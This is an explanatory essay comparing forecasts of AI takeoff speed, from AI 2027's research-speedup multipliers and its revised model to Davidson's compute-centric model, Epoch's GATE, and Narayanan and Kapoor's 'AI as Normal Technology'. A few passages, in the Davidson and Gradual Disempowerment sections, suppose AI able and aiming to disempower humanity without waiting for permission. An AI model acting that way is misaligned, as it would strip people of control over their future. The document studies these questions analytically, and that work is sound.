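A superhuman coder is, by definition, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but research as a whole only fivefold. They break the fivefold gain into effects and guess a range for each. The largest effect comes from moving compute between projects. A team that normally gets 20% of the chips would go only about 1.5 times as fast with all of them, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, the team could go almost five times as fast, so the company could temporarily give all its chips to its most urgent project.

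They then made a similar list of what a superhuman researcher would add to the coder's gains:

| Effect on research speed | Superhuman coder | Further effect of a superhuman researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
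| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| More thought put into choosing experiments | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better judgment in choosing experiments | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Combined multiplier | 5.8 | 417 |
| Multiplier they adopted | 5 | 25 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the figure of 417 because it "feels too high". The coder's multiplier of 5 comes from the same kind of list, and they acknowledge that this is a reason to expect a lower number. But only a large error would matter much. With a coder multiplier of 2.5, the first gap would take about seven and a half months instead of five.

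They replaced 417 with an estimate built from small, informal surveys. They first imagined that all the company's researchers work 30 times as fast, which would leave each with a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at the leading companies depend more on compute. They then extended it to a thirtieth of the compute, which they say gives 22%, for a net speedup of about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8.) They guessed that having 30 times as many workers would multiply the speedup by another 3.

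The next factor is skill. AI 2027 bases it on a survey of eight of its writers' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already employs some of its best people, so AI 2027 uses the square root, 2.5. It then reduces the total to 26 because identical copies of an AI would share blind spots.

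As a check, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how fast overall AI progress would be with 30 copies of every employee working at 30 times normal speed. The answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the present pace and averaged about 5. To get a figure for software alone, they doubled the average, then multiplied it by the same 2.5 for skill, which gave 24.

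They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people and both involve judgment calls that could easily have gone differently. The five employees' answers also support dropping the figure of 417. When asked about individual effects, such as better debugging or smaller experiments, they gave numbers that multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of the total, so people evidently overestimate the total when they guess the parts one by one.

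After the superhuman researcher, the forecast depends almost entirely on research taste. The eight respondents thought a company of people with the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median taste. AI 2027 places a superintelligent researcher two such jumps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the speedup rises from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, AI 2027 multiplies the speedup by a further 8, which already allows for weaker returns.

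The exact size of these jumps has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If taste were worth only a factor of 2 per jump, the superintelligent researcher's multiplier would be 100. With the last factor of 8 unchanged, the same formula would give a takeoff of about 1.2 years. But the survey can only measure differences between people, and the forecast depends on similar gains continuing well above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the best possible taste is at least a thousand times better than the best human's, because they see no sign of gains leveling off among the top researchers. That is a reason to doubt that human ability is the ceiling, but it is little evidence of how much higher the ceiling is. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

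They also use taste to answer the objection, which Aschenbrenner faced too, that tasks AI can't speed up would limit overall progress. AI that couldn't make experiments run any faster could still triple progress by choosing experiments that were three times as informative. This answers the objection in principle. In practice, the effect depends on how much more an excellent researcher can learn from the same experiments, so the argument again relies on the survey of eight people.

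### How uncertain the forecast was

The 80% intervals for the human-only time are extremely wide, running from 2.3 to 380 years in the second gap and from 2.4 to a million years in the third. The forecasters think the top of the last range is probably too high, although progress could slow down drastically if nobody added any chips. As a result of these wide intervals, there is at least a one in ten chance in the simulation that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as exact numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation, along with the fixed supply of compute, which makes the forecast slower.

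They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. For the second gap, three of them gave a median of one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate. Yet they thought humans alone would cross the second gap faster, in 11.5 years instead of 19. Dividing the medians, 11.5 years by one, gives an average speedup of roughly 12 times, compared with more than 60 in the main forecast. So the FutureSearch forecasters seem to have been much more doubtful about how far AI would speed up research. By their numbers, it would take about a year and a half to get from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, which is still a fast takeoff by most people's standards.

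### The critique of the timelines model

The best-known technical critique, by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, was mainly about a different supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. One of its two methods extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic started from METR's figure of 15 minutes at 80% success for the best model of early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland estimated 10 years.

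The two forecasters gave 40% and 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the forecast depends little on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Before the model's other adjustments, requiring ten working years instead of 1.5 months adds less than eight months to the forecast, compared with more than two years on an ordinary exponential curve.

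titotal objected that there was little reason to choose this particular curve. Other curves that also bend upward fit METR's few data points about as well and lead to completely different dates. The model also treated the 15-minute starting point as exact, although METR's measurement had a margin of error, and the published description didn't always match the code.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that he had adjusted the model. He also credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with spotting problems earlier. But he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. In May 2025, he had updated both versions of the model in response to feedback, which moved his median forecast for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

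Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the speedup at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting it would have moved the median forecast about nine months later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project also found a conceptual mistake in the old timelines model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would go on improving twice as fast indefinitely. Faster research would use up the easy improvements sooner.

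The takeoff forecast largely avoids these two errors. Its human-only years already include some allowance for diminishing returns, and its multiplier compares AI and humans working on the same problem at the same stage. The bug would make little difference with larger multipliers. Halfway between 5 and 25, for example, the multiplier would be 11.2 instead of 10.8. The critique still has some bearing on takeoff. Lifland expects a late superhuman coder to be followed by a slow takeoff, because both would suggest that more compute and better algorithms improve ability less than he thought. If he is right, evidence for later dates is also weak evidence for a slower takeoff.

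### The revised model of December 2025

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model that simulates the research process. The model treats coding and research taste as separate skills and allows the supply of compute to grow. It no longer relies on estimates of how many years humans would need for each gap, which Lifland came to see as the weakest part of the old method because nobody knew how to make them.

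Better coding soon stops helping much, since a lab with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for its experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, with research taste fixed, even infinite coding labor speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model. Better taste has no such early limit. An AI with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same experiments. Lifland therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

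The model's developers therefore ask whether taste alone could drive an explosion, without more chips or better coding. Better taste makes research more productive, which improves the AI's software and, in turn, its taste. Two numbers determine whether this loop speeds up. The first, which Lifland calls M, is how many orders of magnitude of research effort the AI gains through better taste when its software becomes ten times as efficient. The second, beta, is how many orders of magnitude of accumulated research that tenfold gain requires. Each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before if M is larger than beta, and more time if beta is larger, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

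In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings, which make research 64 times as fast, would take about nine months at the old ratio and two and a half years at the new one.

Taste alone does not cause an explosion in the median case, but the uncertainty is large. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the old model. Most of the change from the old model comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The team looked at how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability in other areas and applied a similar pace to taste. This is better grounded than the old method, which worked backward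 from a guess about human-only years, though taste may not behave like the skills in those other areas.

The new model has a longer median takeoff than the old one, but it still gives a 38% chance that AI will go from superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as in the old median forecast. It also gives less weight to extremely slow takeoffs, because more chips can keep progress going after the gains from taste fade. Takeoff speed is again linked to when the superhuman coder arrives. Among simulations in which it arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the old median forecast, about twice the share in all simulations.

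### What the forecasters now expect

Lifland's estimates for a fast takeoff are somewhat higher than the model's, at 30% for one within a year and 60% for one within three. This is partly because he expects companies with abundant AI labor to shift toward research that needs less compute.

Kokotajlo described his view as similar. He took the model's results with his own settings and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and he doubts that a later start means a slower takeoff. If AI takes longer to reach the threshold, enough chips may have accumulated by then to make progress afterward extremely fast. His intuition in December 2025 was that events would follow roughly the same sequence as in AI 2027, "just maybe taking a year or two longer to play out".

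Lifland gave his latest figures in the AXRP interview, which was published in August 2026 but recorded earlier. He estimated a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with about a one in five chance of ten years or more. His median dates for the two milestones, about 2032 and 2036, were more than two years apart for the same reason that the simulated total in the original forecast exceeded the sum of its parts. He reported Kokotajlo's median dates as 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for AGI.

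The two-year median is about twice the original forecast, although it starts from a lower milestone. Lifland thinks the most important unknown in a fast takeoff is how quickly AI gains research taste as it becomes more capable. As far as he knew, almost nobody had studied this publicly. He suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them.

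## Gradual takeoff through automation of the whole economy

In *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the decisive year happens inside one AI company, when the wider economy has barely begun to change. Christiano and several economists of automation also expect AI to transform the world, but they think the change will spread through millions of workplaces and be well under way before anyone builds a superintelligence. Their estimates of how long this will take range from a few years to a few decades.

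### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson, the original gradualist, thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading, and Astral Codex Ten cites this as a reason Hanson's position now seems less relevant. Christiano restated the gradual case in 2018 without assuming that the first AIs would be uploaded brains.

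Christiano argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. He argues that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the more intelligent one would.

He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he described a feedback loop in which AI doubles the whole field's speed, then doubles it again after six months, and again after three. But when AI's contribution matches that of human researchers and begins to overtake it, he expects AI to take roughly a year to become twice as useful, not a few weeks.

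Competition for profit is another reason he expects no sudden jump. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, half that amount would have bought a very profitable AI six months earlier, and someone would have wanted those profits. He thinks AlphaGo could break the trend in Go because a large, well-funded lab entered a field of individual programmers, but that an AI company competing with an industry that spends trillions would find far fewer easy gains.

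The hardest case for Christiano is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who have fairly similar brains but different effects on the world. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could jump as a side effect of something else. AI developers, however, try to make every model as useful as they can, which should make usefulness rise more smoothly.

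Yudkowsky accepts the first step of the argument but rejects the second, saying that an earlier system may contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the impact. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold. On chimpanzees, he says humans show that a small change in design can open up a huge range of skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's explanation doesn't rule out that AI researchers will come across such a change too.

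Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker AI would be allowed to transform much of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy. He argues that better translation software wouldn't open borders and better designs wouldn't make it legal to build houses. In his example, an AI company has the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano replied that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that at least one country would probably build them.

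Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would gradually become more useful. The assistants have since improved through many releases, which fits his view, but Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. They came closer to agreeing on a test when Christiano called it very likely that the world economy would grow 10% in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. That growth hasn't happened yet, but Christiano warned that it might come too late to be helpful, so its absence so far is only weak evidence about who is right.

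### Davidson's model: distance divided by speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the gradual view into a quantitative model. He estimates the gap in effective compute between training an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one that can do all of them, then divides it by the growth rate of the largest training runs to get the time between the two. Even at the starting point, automating 20% of work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since workers receive about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion.

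Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude of training compute, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak and mixed. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more steps of that size might cover the distance, which gives about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a lower estimate. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a very speculative extrapolation is that a brain ten times as large would add about 120. An AI model ten times as large needs up to 100 times the training compute, so this comparison gives up to two orders of magnitude.

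The evidence from brains places intelligence on a single scale, but AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson notes in his January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. But automating part of a job is awkward because its tasks depend on each other, and companies can take decades to reorganize around a new tool. If AI progresses faster than companies reorganize, an AI that can easily take over a fifth of a job may not be much weaker than one that can take over all of it.

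He arrived at his three-year median in stages:

| Stage of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Fuller model of human investment, still without help from AI | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

In the model, investment rises sharply once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, because companies and governments then see its value. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. Spending on chip and algorithm research also rises. AI then does a growing share of that research and of all other work, and the resulting economic growth funds still larger training runs.

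The gain from automation depends on the tasks that people still have to do. Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks and people move to the rest. Davidson's formulas for the gain in output are:

smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The smallest gain is for AI that only matches what people produced on each task. The largest is for unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, while the remaining human tasks limit total output. The exponent of 3 is his guess at how strongly they limit it. Output rises 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation, 2 to 8 times at 50%, and 4 to 64 times at 75%. The same formulas apply to research, so it speeds up a little at first and much more toward the end, without a single invention setting off the change.

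Physical equipment limits growth further. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines would raise the world's output only about sixfold. The same workers could speed up chip research about a hundredfold. The supply of compute for experiments similarly limits research on algorithms.

In Davidson's simulations, takeoff has a 10% chance of taking less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 12.5. The fastest cases mostly combine a short distance with plenty of room to move chips into one large training run. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, in which case much of it is already automated when takeoff begins. Measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead, the median takeoff lasts 4.3 years. Automated research is therefore one reason takeoff is so short in Davidson's model, alongside broad automation.

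Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change Davidson's assumptions online, and some of them greatly affect the results. His median assumption is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ calculations. If it would take 10³¹ instead, his probability that takeoff lasts less than a year rises from about 25% to about 40%. A lower requirement leaves less progress to make and more unused chips that companies can quickly switch to training.

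Later estimates of algorithmic progress also point to a faster takeoff. Davidson used a deliberately cautious figure, a doubling of efficiency every two and a half years. Aschenbrenner's figure is half an order of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every seven months. Adding another half an order of magnitude a year from compute gives a total of one order of magnitude a year, twice the average speed in Davidson's simple calculation. Four orders of magnitude would then take four years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI. But some of the growth in compute came from rising spending, which can't continue at that rate for long, and the figure of four orders of magnitude is still a guess. It is also hard to say when takeoff starts, because nobody has a good way to measure what share of the economy's tasks an AI could do.

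Davidson's three-year estimate is for what AI could readily do. He expected actual use to take longer. In the January post, he estimated that going from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for over 95% would take about ten years if the AI does what people want, because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers will resist being replaced, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to a machine. He wasn't confident about this. Companies might keep their best AI for research and then release something superhuman all at once, and a superhuman AI might persuade regulators to allow its use. An AI that was able to defeat humanity and aimed to do so wouldn't wait for permission. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy. In that case, Christiano's early warning would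 mostly not appear.

### GATE: where the money comes from

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much it would be worth investing. GATE is an integrated assessment model, the kind of model that economists use to study climate change and the economy together. It has three parts that form a loop:

1. Spending on chips, data centers and research increases effective compute.
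2. Effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do.
3. AI, people and capital together produce the economy's output, and part of the output pays for more chips and research.

At each point, a benevolent planner in the model divides compute between training more capable AI, which opens up new tasks, and running more copies of existing AI. The planner also divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, and makes both choices to maximize the value of consumption over time. Expanding the supply of chips or other capital too quickly raises its cost, so the planner can't build everything at once. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, which slows growth even when AI does all the work. The model also allows for limits on energy and for the heat that huge amounts of computing would produce.

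*GATE* produces a range of economic futures depending on the user's settings, and growth can accelerate sharply in some of them. Later measurements of algorithmic progress or chip prices therefore change the inputs but can't by themselves show the model to be wrong. The planner is a more serious problem for using the model as a forecast. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each step of automation will take. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of the research they pay for. Optional settings account for these two problems, and both settings reduce investment in AI.

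The model also leaves out the supply of training data and the new kinds of jobs that might appear as old ones disappear. It places all tasks on one scale of difficulty and doesn't separate manual from cognitive work, so it treats a robot that can repair a pipe as an AI with more effective compute. These simplifications make the model better at showing how automation pays for itself than how long it would take to automate a particular industry.

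### Why most of the value may lie outside research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who all worked on GATE at Epoch AI, have argued that the fast-takeoff scenarios give too much weight to research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings, and the rest from things like better management and the spread of existing knowledge. So an AI that only did research would leave most sources of growth untouched, while an AI that could do ordinary jobs would add to all of them.

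They also argue that research takes more than thinking. A medical researcher has to prepare samples, run equipment, supervise people and deal with experiments that go wrong. An AI that could do all of this could also do many other jobs. So by the time AI has fully automated research, it should already be automating much of the economy.

This is convincing for medicine and engineering but less so for AI research, which Aschenbrenner singled out because people do it almost entirely on computers. The historical figure measures what research achieved with a slowly growing number of human researchers, so it can't show what would happen if research effort suddenly grew a thousandfold. And even if most of the value lies in ordinary work, AI companies may automate their own research first. Erdil and Barnett's case against a takeoff inside one laboratory therefore still needs a reason why automated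 AI research would run into limits, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

A gradual takeoff could still have large economic effects. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu consider it plausible that the economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now if AI can replace most human labor. The supply of human workers grows slowly, but an economy could use the output of its AI workers to build more of them. In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work, so they now have a financial interest in this view.

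### Laine's history of the future

Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) tells a story at roughly this pace. From 2025 to 2027, AI advances fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. Software becomes cheap to write, and governments begin to take notice. From 2027 to 2030, people get used to each advance before the next one arrives, so AGI does not appear on any single day. Companies learn to run on AI labor, and a race to build robots begins. In the 2030s, most white-collar work disappears and robots build an increasingly automated physical economy.

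In Laine's scenario, AI companies have superintelligence well before the world has that robot economy. The takeoff would then be over by the AI Futures Project's milestones but still in progress by economic measures. Automation takes time because AI is harder to train for work without a clear test of success, and because robots need factories, materials and power. Laine bases his dates on his judgment of how such obstacles would interact, not on a model like Davidson's.

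AI doesn't take over in the story, but ordinary people don't end up in charge either. They can live comfortably, but the economy no longer needs their work. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Laine and Luke Drago, develops this worry by comparing such an economy to those that depend on oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and one funded by AI might have even less.

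### Why a slow takeoff can still end badly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improves gradually and no AI plans to seize power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as what they buy and how they vote. These institutions also serve people because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can neglect human interests and still prosper.

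This process can happen without anyone intending harm, because each decision to hand over a task can make sense to the person who makes it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that relies more on AI. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in others. If most income goes to the owners of AI, they can spend it on lobbying and media, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages has less reason to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to meet even their basic needs.

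Obedient AIs could help people prevent this by warning them of the danger and advising them on rules to agree on. But an AI that faithfully serves one company would also help that company compete, and an agreement has to hold for its rivals too. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening democratic control. A takeoff over decades leaves far more time for such measures than one that lasts a year. But in this scenario people would be needed less every year, which would weaken their power to insist on these measures.

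## AI as Normal Technology: decades of gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if AI research moves very fast. They expect a change closer to the arrival of electricity than to the scenarios of Davidson and Laine, who both describe AI taking over most human work within roughly a decade or two. The Knight Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out.

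"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. The word doesn't mean minor, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The paper presents this view both as a prediction and as advice on how to treat AI. The prediction is a median expectation, with no probabilities attached. It leaves out military AI, which the paper says needs a separate analysis. This is a sizeable gap, because a race with China is central to both AI 2027 and Situational Awareness.

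### Speed limits at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and diffusion, which spreads the products into everyday use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. An advance in methods has to pass through all the later stages before it changes the economy.

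| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable methods | Large language models | Cost of computing, crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | AI code editor | Unreliability, the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits, time needed to learn |
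| Adaptation | Firms, institutions and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalization | Reorganization, regulation, the need for collective action |

The limits on diffusion are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will do in practice. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help detect sepsis before the doctor does. Regulators such as the US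 Food and Drug Administration add further requirements, and "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that diffusion in such areas will stay slow.

Developers also need real-world experience to make a product reliable. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this loop took more than two decades, because crashes are harmful and companies could expand each round of testing only by a limited amount. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the general problem that an AI can often do a task long before anyone can trust it to do the task every time.

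This gap can take a long time to close because testing limits how fast a company can establish that its system is safe, however fast the system learns. Suppose the company will accept one serious failure in 10,000 trips. To be 95% confident that the system meets that standard, the company needs about 30,000 trips in a row without a serious failure. It may need to repeat the test after every major change to the software.

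Even where nobody's life is at risk, organizations have a lot of unwritten knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to repeat the learning process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, while privacy concerns limit how much data firms share. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people. They doubt that societies will let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and they think societies shouldn't.

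"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical example, the electrification of factories, from the economic historian Paul David. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had still not shown up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change their hiring and training. They worked out how to make these changes by experimenting across many industries.

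Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making AI available quickly doesn't mean people will use it heavily. A new model, unlike an electric motor, can reach millions of people on the day of its release. But in one survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Some institutions barely change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

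Electrification is good evidence that a technology can be available for decades before firms learn to use it well. The example applies to AI only if firms have to reorganize to benefit from it, and Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would require little reorganization. So electrification isn't evidence of how fast AI would spread if it became as flexible as a person. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build such an AI before the slow process of real-world learning has taken place.

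"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that automation changes which work is valuable. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. So an AI that could do all of today's valuable work might not be able to do all the work that is valuable later. The paper predicts that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. It quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect the truck, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers. Levy expects people to keep doing these tasks after highway driving is automated.

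### Why exam scores say little about jobs

Forecasters who expect fast progress often point to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. "AI as Normal Technology" questions whether these tests measure what people take them to measure, a property called construct validity. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and few of the skills lawyers use at work. A computer can easily grade whether an AI has assigned a legal request to the right area of law. Automating legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to grade automatically because lawyers disagree about strategy and there is no single right answer.

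Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work, so people who watch benchmarks will overestimate AI's practical effects. Forecasting questions have the same weakness, because forecasters need precisely defined outcomes. For example, the Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" is really about exam questions in math, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but that is weak evidence about whether AI could replace a physicist.

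"AI as Normal Technology" favors building the product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. Such studies usually find modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them, though translators and copywriters have lost a substantial number of jobs. These studies are better evidence of AI's present usefulness than exam scores, but their results can be out of date because a careful trial takes time, and a much better model may be available when it ends.

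### What they say about self-improvement

For Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team, the speed of takeoff depends on what happens once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor spend only a few paragraphs on this. They accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving the methods used to build AI, might speed up progress in those methods without limit. But they think it more likely that AI's role in AI research will keep growing gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

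"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether more research always means more progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers might repeat this pattern if they all pursued similar ideas. But the study is weak evidence about machines because it covers human scientists, who have limited time to read and careers to protect.

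Recursive self-improvement (RSI) matters little to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they don't think it will lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, and better technical design can't remove them. They also say the field is nowhere near achieving RSI. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we’re wrong if RSI is achieved".

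The footnote is consistent with the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expect the external bottlenecks to hold even against a self-improving AI, but they aren't certain, and self-improvement would be the most severe test of that expectation. Evidence about automated AI research should therefore affect how confident readers are in the thesis, even though Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the question as central.

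### The AI 2027 team's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group argues that they look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive users will determine the pace of change. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors have started consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It thinks AI spreads this easily because AI resembles a person in some ways, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would consult a paralegal.

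Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that such figures can hide how little people rely on AI. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI in some form, including to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and both are compatible with many doctors trying AI and few changing how they practice, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect at an early stage.

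The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument, based on who uses AI in its scenario. The users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models in their own work. If an intelligence explosion happens inside one of them, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't delay it. A superintelligence could then help overcome the bureaucracy that slows down everyone else.

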